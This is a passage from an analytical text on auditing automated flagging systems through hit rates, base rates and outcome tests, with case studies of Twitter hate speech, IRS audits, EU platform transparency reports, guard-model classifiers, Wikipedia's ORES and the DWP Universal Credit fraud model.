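The direct remedy for selective labels is to review a random sample of unflagged items. For example, Tonneau and colleagues audited Twitter by drawing samples from all 375 million public tweets posted on September 21, 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company, and checking five months later which ones were still online. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Only about 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and their authors may have deleted some of those. The researchers could not have worked out that share from the removed tweets alone.

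A random sample gives an operator its base rates, its catch rate and the true risk of low-scoring items. It also provides training examples that the old model didn't select. If the reviewers judge flagged and unflagged items in one queue, without knowing which were flagged, they can't copy the model's decisions.

The main obstacle is that violations are rare. At a base rate of 0.29%, reviewers have to read about 345 tweets to find one hateful one. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best available models scored highest. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that top band is hateful, compared with about one in 670 among the rest. An auditor can save effort by sampling the top band more heavily and weighting the results to match the full population. The estimate for the remaining tweets will still be rough unless the sample is large.

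Reviewers' mistakes also distort the measured base rate more when hateful tweets are rare. Suppose reviewers recognise every hateful tweet but wrongly label 1% of harmless ones as hateful. The measured base rate would be about 1.3%, more than four times the true figure. If they wrongly label 2% of another group's harmless tweets, perhaps because they misread its dialect, that group's measured base rate would be about 2.3%. The auditor would conclude that the second group was much more hateful even though the true rates were identical.

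Requiring two out of three reviewers to agree would reduce a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, but only if their errors were independent. If all three misread the same slang, the majority decision will be wrong too. Random sampling removes bias in which items reviewers see, but it can't correct a bias they share or settle what the rule ought to mean.

Random checks can also burden people who have done nothing suspicious. Reading a public tweet doesn't burden its author, but in a random tax audit, an examiner closely checks nearly every line of someone's return. The IRS still does a small number of these audits because it needs them to estimate how common errors are.

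### Counting returns or dollars

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 of the IRS's random audits to study how the choice of target affects who gets audited. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Across about 148 million returns, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes.

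They then simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of these claimants for audit, the same share that the IRS audited. Some of the models predicted how much each person had overclaimed in tax credits, while others predicted the total tax the person had under-reported, including tax on hidden income. For comparison, the researchers also selected returns as if they already knew the true amounts.

| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
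|---|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total under-reporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total under-reporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the racial gap but barely changes the hit rate. If a hit is a return with any under-reported tax, the hit rate is 89.1% for the model that targets credits and 90.2% for the model that targets total under-reporting. The average amounts under-reported are $5,952 and $10,164, respectively. Someone who compared only the hit rates would think the two models did about equally well and might never check which taxpayers each one selected.

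The gap reverses because the groups tend to make different kinds of errors. Black claimants more often claim a child who doesn't meet the rules, which Elzayn and colleagues think may partly reflect lower marriage rates and rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify, and few of them are Black. Prediction errors add to the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check parentage, and the father's details are missing for 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 36.9% of those claimed by others.

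A model can also target either the chance of an error or its size. If one tax return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 30% chance of a $10,000 error, a model that maximises the hit rate selects the first for audit, while one that maximises the money recovered selects the second, because its expected error is $3,000 rather than $450.

An early account of the study, Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), reported that targeting the likelihood of under-reporting at least $100 would lead to more audits of Black taxpayers, and that targeting the amount would lead to fewer. In the 2024 version, the effect depended on what was being predicted. When the target was total under-reporting, predicting the chance of an error produced a higher audit rate for Black claimants, relative to others, than predicting the amount. When the target was overclaimed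 credits, the effect went the other way. The decision to count all unpaid tax instead of only overclaimed credits reversed the gap in audit rates between Black claimants and others.

Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants, but the extra tax found would more than cover the difference. The IRS has since introduced a new system for scoring these claims. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) reviewed the changes and said in September 2024 that it didn't have the data to assess whether they would reduce the racial gap.

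A group's hit rate may be lower only because its errors are larger, as with the benefits office that investigates costly claims on weaker evidence. If an unnecessary audit does $500 worth of harm and a missed error does as much harm as the money lost, the best threshold for an audit is a 50% chance of error when the possible error is $500, but about 5% when it is $10,000.

In content moderation, the choice is more often between counting posts and counting accounts. Suppose a system flags 1,000 posts from one group. One spammer wrote 500 of them, all violations, and 500 other users wrote one each, of which 300 are violations. The hit rate is 80% per post but about 60% per account. If a second group has no such spammer and a hit rate of 70% by either measure, the first group's flags are more accurate than the second's per post but less accurate per account.

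## Hit rates in content moderation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, now requires the largest platforms to publish hit rates for their automated moderation. Article 42(2)(c) applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and obliges them to give accuracy figures "broken down by each official language of the Member States". Companies used to choose their own format, but a common template has applied since July 2025, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) explains. Platforms must now report accuracy, precision (the hit rate) and recall (the catch rate), overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

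Platforms report every six months. The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a second round from August for most platforms, so an auditor can start to check whether a gap between two languages persists. Arabic isn't one of the 24 languages, so these figures would not have covered most of the Palestinian comments for which Meta lowered its thresholds in 2023.

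### The first platform figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports from eight social networks, which cover the second half of 2025. In the table, accuracy, precision and recall are the platforms' own overall figures, and the share of violations is calculated from those three.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items | Breakdown |
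|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–10% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 75% | none |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no value fits | by country |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% | by country |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | 75% | 7 languages |
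| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% | by country |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% | by country |

Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn. They first count it among the four platforms that reported by language, but later criticise it for reporting by country. The first version is probably right, because they give the number of languages LinkedIn covered. They also write that only three platforms reported by country, and those three are Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

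Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries as a stand-in. This works poorly for countries with several languages. If a system handled Dutch posts well and French posts badly, Belgium's figure would average the two.

Facebook's accuracy can be 1.0000 while its recall is 0.52 because accuracy counts every harmless post that the system leaves alone as a correct decision. If 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall catches 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 0.9995. Facebook's other figures seem to have only two meaningful decimals, and 0.9995 rounded to two decimals is 1.00. In the same example, a system that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.999.

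YouTube's recall of 0.15% is much stranger, because it means that the system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If just a tenth of these were correct automated flags, that recall would imply two billion violations. The figure more likely describes something narrower than YouTube's moderation as a whole. YouTube also gave ranges where the template asks for single values, so its figures are less precise than their four decimals suggest.

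### What the platforms tested their systems on

The three figures together give a clue to which items a platform used for its test. Let *A* be accuracy, *H* precision, *c* recall and *p* the share of violations among the tested items. The system's mistakes are the violations it misses, *p*(1 − *c*), and its mistaken flags, which the arithmetic behind the false-positive formula puts at *pc*(1 − *H*) / *H*. So

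1 − *A* = *p* × [(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *H*) / *H*].

For TikTok, this gives *p* = 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. It is not plausible that three-quarters of the posts on X or nearly all the videos on TikTok broke the rules, so these platforms must have tested their systems on something other than a random sample. They may have used items that a model or a user had already reported. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube seem to have used something closer to ordinary content.

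The calculation assumes that all three figures describe the same decisions, and it is only rough if a platform averaged over languages or types of rule. Snapchat's figures can't describe the same decisions. If 6% of flags are mistaken and 5% of violations are missed, errors make up at most 11% of the tested items, so accuracy must be at least 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026) exists in two versions, from February and April.

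X's and Facebook's recall figures aren't comparable because their tests were so different. If X tested its system on posts already under suspicion, its 98.65% would leave out every violation that nobody had noticed. Facebook's 52% may look worse only because Facebook searched harder for violations it had missed.

Precision also depends on the test items. For example, Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt MTikGuard, a published system for keeping harmful TikTok videos away from children, and ran it on 790 clips. About 75% of the clips were violations, the same share that X's figures imply. Subasi and Chudziak reported false-positive rates and miss rates by language but not hit rates, which can be calculated from their counts.

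| Language of the clip | Harmless clips flagged | Violations missed | Hit rate in the test | Hit rate if 1% of clips were violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 4 of 188 (2.1%) | 98% | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 14 of 142 (9.9%) | 16 of 340 (4.7%) | 96% | 9% |
| Not identified | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 0 of 62 (0%) | 97% | 6% |

The hit rates in the test are very high and nearly equal. But if only one clip in 100 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, nine out of ten flags would be wrong, and flags on clips in an unidentified language would be right only slightly more than half as often as flags on English clips. A platform that publishes a precision of 97% from a test like this has therefore shown very little about the accuracy of the flags its users receive.

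The higher false-positive rate for unidentified languages may be due to chance, because it rests on two clips out of 12. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that their test had about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw. They did find a reliable difference at an earlier stage, in how much of a clip's text the system reads. MTikGuard reads at most 64 word pieces (the fragments into which a language model splits text) of a clip's speech and on-screen writing. Vietnamese text breaks into more pieces, so it reads 57% of the text in the median Vietnamese clip and 76% in the median English one. They didn't retrain the system with a longer limit, so nobody knows whether the lost text changes any decisions. If it does, it probably weakens predictions for Vietnamese.

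### A gap between two languages

Suppose a platform does test its system on random posts, 100,000 in German and 100,000 in Slovak, and that reviewers judge them all correctly.

| | German | Slovak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Violations flagged | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 420 |
| Accuracy | 99.10% | 98.98% |
| Precision | 97% | 89% |
| Recall | 80% | 85% |

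The platform publishes only the last three rows. Precision alone shows that 11 in 100 flags on Slovak posts are mistaken, compared with 3 in 100 on German posts. This gap doesn't by itself prove that Slovak posts face a lower threshold.

If an auditor also knows accuracy and recall, the formula above gives a violation rate of 4% in both languages, and the flag rate, *pc* / *H*, is then 3.3% for German and 3.8% for Slovak. The system flags Slovak posts more often, and its Slovak flags are correct less often, so the robust outcome test indicates a lower threshold for Slovak. The higher recall for Slovak supports this reading, since a lower threshold catches more violations but also produces more mistakes. If Slovak had lower recall as well as lower precision, weaker predictions would be a more natural explanation.

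Rounding can remove this information. If the platform publishes accuracy to two decimals, German and Slovak both get 0.99, and the German flag rate could be anything from about 1.8% to 5.5%. The Slovak range is almost identical. The platform could easily publish four decimals instead.

Chance is a bigger problem when an auditor compares the best and worst languages in a long list. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a system with the same true error rate, 10%, in every language. With 20 languages and 100 test cases in each, the best and worst measured rates differed by 11 points on average. With 400 cases in each, they still differed by almost six. The gaps would be the same for a true hit rate of 90%. An eight-point gap between German and Slovak would therefore mean little if the auditor had reviewed only 100 flags from each and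 picked them because they had the highest and lowest hit rates in the list. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap arises by chance.

A difference in the mix of violations can also create a gap in hit rates between languages. A platform's flags might be right 97% of the time for spam and 60% for hate speech, in both German and Slovak. If 90% of German flags and 70% of Slovak flags are for spam, the overall hit rates are about 93% and 86%. An auditor would need the hit rate for each type of violation in each language to see that the system treats the two languages alike.

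### Who checks the flags

Each precision figure depends on reviewers' judgments, and biased or poorly qualified reviewers can hide a gap or create one. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports, compared how many moderators speak each language. Facebook and Instagram together listed 2,961 for Spanish, three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Meta also uses Spanish speakers for content from outside the EU, so the Spanish total overstates its capacity for EU content. The people who measure precision may not be the moderators, but a company with one Maltese-speaking moderator may struggle to find several independent reviewers for a Maltese sample.

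The Danish figures also give a kind of hit rate for human flaggers. For every 100 items that users reported as illegal, Facebook took nine moderation actions and X took 64. For every 100 items reported by "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise, Facebook took only three actions and Pinterest took 96. The reports concern different content, so the rates needn't be equal, but a gap this wide between Facebook and Pinterest may reflect the platforms' standards as much as the reporters' judgement.

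Outsiders can't recheck the flags. Platforms must send the EU a record of each decision to restrict content, and the public can download these records, but they don't include the content itself. The counts also often differ from those in the platforms' own reports. For actions that LinkedIn took on its own initiative under its own rules, Trujillo and colleagues found 150,000 in the EU database and 4 million in LinkedIn's report.

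Meta estimated that more than 90% of its worldwide removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. Its EU figures for the second half of the year were 96% and 97%. The EU figures cover only automated moderation, while the worldwide ones cover all removals, so both sets may be right. Meta has since said that it is using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the flagging model, the estimated base rate will leave them out.

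### Hit rates on ordinary tweets

Tonneau and colleagues' labelled sample of one day on Twitter lets researchers measure hit rates on ordinary posts directly. Tonneau and colleagues checked which hateful tweets Twitter had removed and tested how well current models could find them in eight languages. They tried several open models and Google's Perspective API, which did best, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

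No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets but flagged so many others that its hit rate was very low. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful, using crude or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. The models did worst in non-European languages, and did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has more training data.

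These results are hard to reconcile with precision of 96% or more, unless most of what platforms flag is easier to recognise than hate speech. Twitter's removals fit that explanation. After controlling for differences between authors and tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A platform could have a high overall hit rate and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags as hateful.

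Tonneau and colleagues also simulated moderators who review the highest-ranked tweets first, with tweets ranked by hate score and early engagement. With the staffing Twitter had reported, this would have noticeably reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese almost unmoderated.

In a system like this, staffing sets the threshold. A small team reviews only the top of its queue, where violations are most common, so its hit rate may be high. The outcome test would then correctly indicate that posts in the understaffed language face a higher threshold for removal. However, the people attacked in the unreviewed posts would be unlikely to see this as favourable treatment.

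### False positives without the misses

Sabadin and colleagues measured false-positive and miss rates for five openly available systems in 11 languages. Three were guard models, which companies use to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, where experts had written or checked hateful statements and harmless lookalikes. The harmless cases included posts that quote hate speech to criticise it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing, so a system had to identify them by their meaning.

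The table gives results for one guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters. The hit rates are calculated on the assumption that 10% of the posts are hateful.

| | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Hit rate at a 10% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 12% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 11% |

The model misses more than three-quarters of the hateful posts in Hindi. Hindi also has the lowest false positive rate, which could make it look best treated if that were the only measure, but the rate is low because the model flags less Hindi of any kind. The hit rate does reveal the problem here, since the model is barely more likely to flag a hateful Hindi post than a harmless one.

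The simplest of the five systems, a list of offensive words, shows an extreme form of the same trade-off. It flagged 53% of the harmless English cases. In Arabic it flagged 4% of the harmless cases but missed every hateful one, because few of its Arabic words matched anything.

Native speakers who had labelled the same cases were reliably better than the systems at telling hateful cases from harmless ones in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The test is deliberately hard and uses the guard models for something other than their usual job, so real false-positive rates should be much lower. Sabadin and Harding also work for Tuteliq, which builds competing systems. The pattern across languages is more informative than the absolute rates.

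### Flag rates by the identity a sentence mentions

Flag rates are the easiest figures to collect because nobody has to judge whether a flag was right. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared flag rates for three guard models, including the same version of Qwen3Guard, and four filters that developers use to clean training data. They grouped English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by the gender or region of the people mentioned.

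Llama-Guard, Meta's guard model, flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30% of sentences about women and 19% of those about men. The difference was largest for Central Americans. It flagged 96% of sentences about them, compared with 26% for other regions. Qwen3Guard's rates differed in the same directions.

This is a benchmark test, with the usual weakness that the groups' sentences may differ in other ways. A blocklist of sexual words flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a general toxicity classifier flagged only 8%. Many of these sentences may therefore have been sexual material, perhaps advertising, which would explain some of the guard models' flags. The comparison also used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the gap could be different for ordinary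 sentences about the same people.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences from the study they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged, so by their standard the hit rates were 11.5% and 8.7%. These figures pool all the groups, so they can't be used for an outcome test. The researchers also oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably lowered the hit rates. In addition, a student deciding what to remove from training data applies a different rule from a guard model screening a chatbot.

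Flag rates also depend on what counts as a flag. Qwen3Guard can label a sentence safe, unsafe or controversial. Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag, while Sabadin and colleagues did not. When they tried counting it for a smaller version of the model, the share of harmless cases flagged rose from 40–50% to 78–85% in 10 of the 11 languages.

### Edits on either side of a Wikipedia threshold

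A flag can also change how often people act on an item, regardless of the item's merits. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) measured this on Wikipedia in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*. Volunteers there review recent edits and revert (undo) bad ones. Anyone can edit without an account, and the list of recent edits then shows their internet address instead of a username. Moderators tend to distrust these unregistered editors.

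A model called ORES scores each edit between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. An optional tool marks edits in different colours when they pass thresholds labelled "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging". Volunteers can see both the colour and whether the editor has an account.

An edit that scores just above a threshold should be about as good as one that scores just below it, but only the first gets the flag. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore the effect of the flag. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. TeBlunthuis and colleagues applied it to edits within 0.03 of a threshold on 23 language editions, from January 2019 to March 2020. They counted an edit as reverted if someone else undid it within 48 hours, and fitted the model

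log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α*<sub>1</sub>(*s* − *k*) + *τF* + *α*<sub>2</sub>(*s* − *k*)*F* + *w*.

*P* is the probability of a revert, *s* is the score, *k* is the threshold, and *F* is 1 for flagged edits and 0 for others. *τ* is the jump in the probability of a revert at the threshold. The two *α* terms allow that probability to rise smoothly with the score, at different rates on each side of the threshold, and *w* allows for differences between language editions.

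| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, volunteers reverted unregistered editors two to three times as often as registered editors whose edits had about the same score. Flagging at the "likely damaging" threshold narrowed the gap from 18 percentage points to about six, because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered editors, while the increase for unregistered editors was smaller. At the highest threshold, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors, but this result is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits at that threshold.

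Flags didn't always narrow gaps in revert rates. Among registered editors, a "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a profile page, who are often new, and from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

An auditor who counted reverts as hits would misread these figures. Just above the "likely damaging" threshold, the hit rates would be 50% for unregistered editors and 45% for registered ones, which suggests a slightly higher standard for flagging unregistered editors. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues also compared ORES scores with labels from volunteers who judged edits without seeing who made them. By those labels, the model overestimates the risk that unregistered editors' edits are damaging, so the effective threshold for flagging them is probably lower than for registered editors. That check covered all scores, not just those near the threshold, but it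 avoids relying on judgements that depend on the editor's status.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked for mistaken reverts, which they defined as reverts that a third person undid. Among reverts of unregistered editors, the share undone fell from 3.08% just below the "likely damaging" threshold to 2.81% just above it. This is evidence of a higher hit rate, meaning that a revert was slightly more likely to be justified when the model had flagged the edit. They took it as evidence of a lower false-positive rate, but that rate is a share of good edits, not of reverts. Volunteers reverted 50.2% of edits just above the threshold, compared with 33.5% just below it, so the number of disputed reverts rose from about 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits. An unregistered editor who had done nothing wrong was therefore more likely to be reverted above the threshold.

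## Hit rates in a benefit-fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes figures on how often a fraud model flags people in different groups and how often those flags are right. The model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, gives the figures as ratios between groups, without the underlying rates. An outsider can still run the outcome test and the robust outcome test, because both need only the ratios.

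### How the model screens advances

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for a repayable advance of up to their estimated first payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Fraudsters exploited the scheme soon after applications went online. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that the department had received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (cited in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

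The department began using the model in 2021–22. DWP's December 2025 transparency record, titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* like the fairness assessment, describes a classifier that learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that the model flags claimants whose scores are above a threshold. The department doesn't give the threshold, and it withholds the model's architecture and training data under a freedom-of-information exemption for crime prevention.

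Each flag, which the department calls a referral, goes to an employee who reviews the available information and approves or refuses the advance. If the employee refuses it, the department counts the referral as correct. Reviewers don't see a risk rating and don't know that the model flagged the case. The department also mixes in control cases that the model didn't rate as high-risk.

These precautions remove much of the anchoring that can inflate a hit rate when reviewers know what a model suggested. But reviewers can presumably still see a claimant's age and nationality, and they know something prompted the review. If control cases are rare, a reviewer could reasonably treat every case as suspicious.

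A refusal also isn't proof of fraud. The claimant can ask for another advance, and the underlying Universal Credit claim may still succeed. Any mistaken refusals would inflate the hit rate.

### The random sample

DWP sends reviewers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. This reduces the selective labels problem, because it reveals some of the fraud that the model misses. DWP combines this sample "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests. It finds that the refusal rate among high-risk requests is 2.9 times the rate in the combined sample, and describes the model as about three times as effective as random checks.

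"Equal proportions" can't mean that half the sample is high-risk and half is low-risk. If reviewers refuse a share *H* of high-risk requests and a share *L* of low-risk ones, they would refuse (*H* + *L*) / 2 of such a sample. The model's advantage would be

2*H* / (*H* + *L*),

which can't be more than 2, even if the low-risk requests contain no fraud at all. For an advantage of 2.9, high-risk requests can make up at most about 34% of the sample.

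The phrase probably means that the department samples the same percentage of high-risk and low-risk requests, for example 1% of each. The sample would then have the same mix as all the requests the model scores, and its refusal rate would estimate the base rate.

If so, the published ratios also limit how much fraud the model can catch. The catch rate is the flag rate multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the base rate, which here is 2.9 times the flag rate. The department doesn't publish the flag rate, but it reports that the model refers people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. Since the model can't refer more than 100% of the older group, it refers at most about 2% of the younger one. The 35–44 group is the largest, and given the ratios for the other age groups, the overall flag rate is at most about 4%. The model would therefore catch at most about 12%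 of the requests that reviewers would refuse if they saw them all.

The hit rate is harder to estimate. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025) reported about 7,000 refusals over three years following referrals by the model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a summary of a report by the civil liberties group, says the model scores almost a million claims a year. On those figures, about 0.23% of scored requests are flagged and then refused. If the model flags no more than 4% of requests, its hit rate is at least about 6%.

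The department estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, at most 7.5% of the money paid. If the same share of requests is fraudulent, the hit rate is at most 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%. This upper figure is less reliable, because it is based on money instead of requests and leaves out fraud that staff stopped before payment. Still, most of the people the model flags have probably made a legitimate request.

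### The ratios for 2024–25

The referral ratio compares flag rates, and the correct-referral ratio compares hit rates. The last two columns show what the outcome test and the robust outcome test suggest about each group's effective threshold.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | Outcome test | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Higher threshold | Inconclusive |
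| Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Higher threshold | Inconclusive |
| Ages 45–54 | Ages 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| Ages 66 and over | Ages 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | No clear difference | Inconclusive |
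| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Lower threshold | Inconclusive |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Lower threshold | Inconclusive |

All of these ratios except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. The department calls a difference "notable" only if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25, so the 0.86 for ages 45–54 doesn't qualify. But the robust test depends only on the direction of each difference, so for that test it matters more that the 0.86 is statistically significant.

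### Older claimants

The model flags people in each of the three oldest groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, and those flags are correct less often. This meets the robust test's condition for a lower effective threshold for the older groups.

Suppose the model flags 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, with a hit rate of 20%. For every 10,000 requests, it flags 200, and reviewers refuse 40 of them. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratios imply 560 flags and about 65 refusals. The 360 extra flags lead to only about 25 extra refusals. Roughly three times as many legitimate requests go to a reviewer.

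The robust test could be wrong here if the model is worse at distinguishing fraud from legitimate requests among older people. This would still be a fault in the model, but fixing it would require more accurate predictions, not a higher threshold for older people.

Inflated scores are another possible explanation. For example, fraudsters might once have used older people's identities, and a model trained on those cases would keep overestimating the fraud risk of real older claimants after the fraudsters changed their methods. The department says retraining should help by aligning the model better with current fraud risks. It gives no sign of using separate written thresholds for different ages.

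The figures for people aged 66 and over need extra caution because these people make up only 0.1% of cases, perhaps 1,000 requests a year. They can claim Universal Credit only through a younger partner or because the government has moved them from tax credits, an older benefit. Their circumstances are therefore unusual in the model's training data, which comes mostly from younger people. Even so, a ratio of 49 is very large. If the model flags 1% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, it flags almost half of those from people aged 66 and over.

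Most of the model's flags for people aged 66 and over were wrong, however accurate it is for other groups. The hit rate for ages 25–34 can't exceed 100%, so the rate can't exceed about 82% for ages 35–44 or about 19% for ages 66 and over. Reviewers must have approved at least four in five of the flagged advances in the oldest group.

### Nationality

The model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, with about the same hit rate. If the estimated hit-rate ratio of 0.97 were exact, it would just meet the robust test's condition for a lower threshold, but the true ratio could easily be slightly above 1.

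Equal hit rates don't establish a common threshold either. If obvious frauds made up a larger share of the flagged requests from non-UK nationals, they would raise that group's hit rate and could hide a lower threshold.

In its results, DWP calls the hit rates for UK and non-UK nationals "equivalent", but in its overall assessment, it lists non-UK nationals among the groups with a "reduced likelihood" of correct referrals. The data support only the first description. DWP nevertheless promises to reduce the disparity by retraining the model.

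The figures do show that innocent non-UK nationals face more checks. If two groups have the same hit rate but the second is flagged at 2.27 times the rate of the first, the second also has 2.27 times as many mistaken flags per request. Unless the groups' base rates are very different, a legitimate request from a non-UK national is more than twice as likely to go to a reviewer as one from a UK national.

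### Results that the department calls good

The department treats a result as "good" when the referral and correct-referral ratios are both above 1 or both below it, but the robust test is inconclusive in those cases. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below, the department investigates further. This includes the case where a group is referred more often but its referrals are correct less often. Under the robust test, that pattern indicates a lower threshold for the group.

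DWP says consistent ratios suggest that the model flags a group at a rate in line with how common fraud is in that group. But the correct-referral ratio compares fraud among flagged requests, not all requests, so it doesn't measure how common fraud is.

The department's rule has some basis. When the model applies the same threshold to every group, a group with a lower base rate will usually have fewer flags and a lower hit rate. But a group with a very low base rate can have fewer flags than others even if its threshold is lower. The couples' figures could fit either explanation. The table shows 10,000 requests from single claimants and two possible versions of 10,000 requests from couples.

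| | Flagged requests | Refusals | Hit rate | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single claimants | 100 at 36% risk, 100 at 4% | 40 | 20% | 4% |
| Couples, same threshold | 4 at 36% risk, 162 at 4% | about 8 | 4.8% | 4% |
| Couples, lower threshold | 18 at 36% risk, 148 at 1% | about 8 | 4.8% | 1% |

Both versions give the published ratios, 0.83 and 0.24. In the second, the model flags 148 couples whose requests it would have passed without review if they had come from single people. All but one or two of those requests are legitimate.

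A group's threshold can't be higher than its hit rate. The couples' hit rate is 24% of the single claimants' hit rate, so a common threshold could be no higher than that. If reviewers refuse one in five flagged requests from single claimants, for example, a common threshold would have to be below 5%. If single claimants' borderline requests then turned out to have a risk of 8%, the threshold for couples would have to be lower than the one for single claimants.

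Couples may not benefit from being flagged less often. With hit rates of 20% for single claimants and 4.8% for couples, the model mistakenly flags about 160 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants and 158 of every 10,000 from couples. If the hit rate for single claimants were above about 21%, the model would mistakenly flag a larger share of requests from couples than from single claimants, even though it flags couples less often overall.

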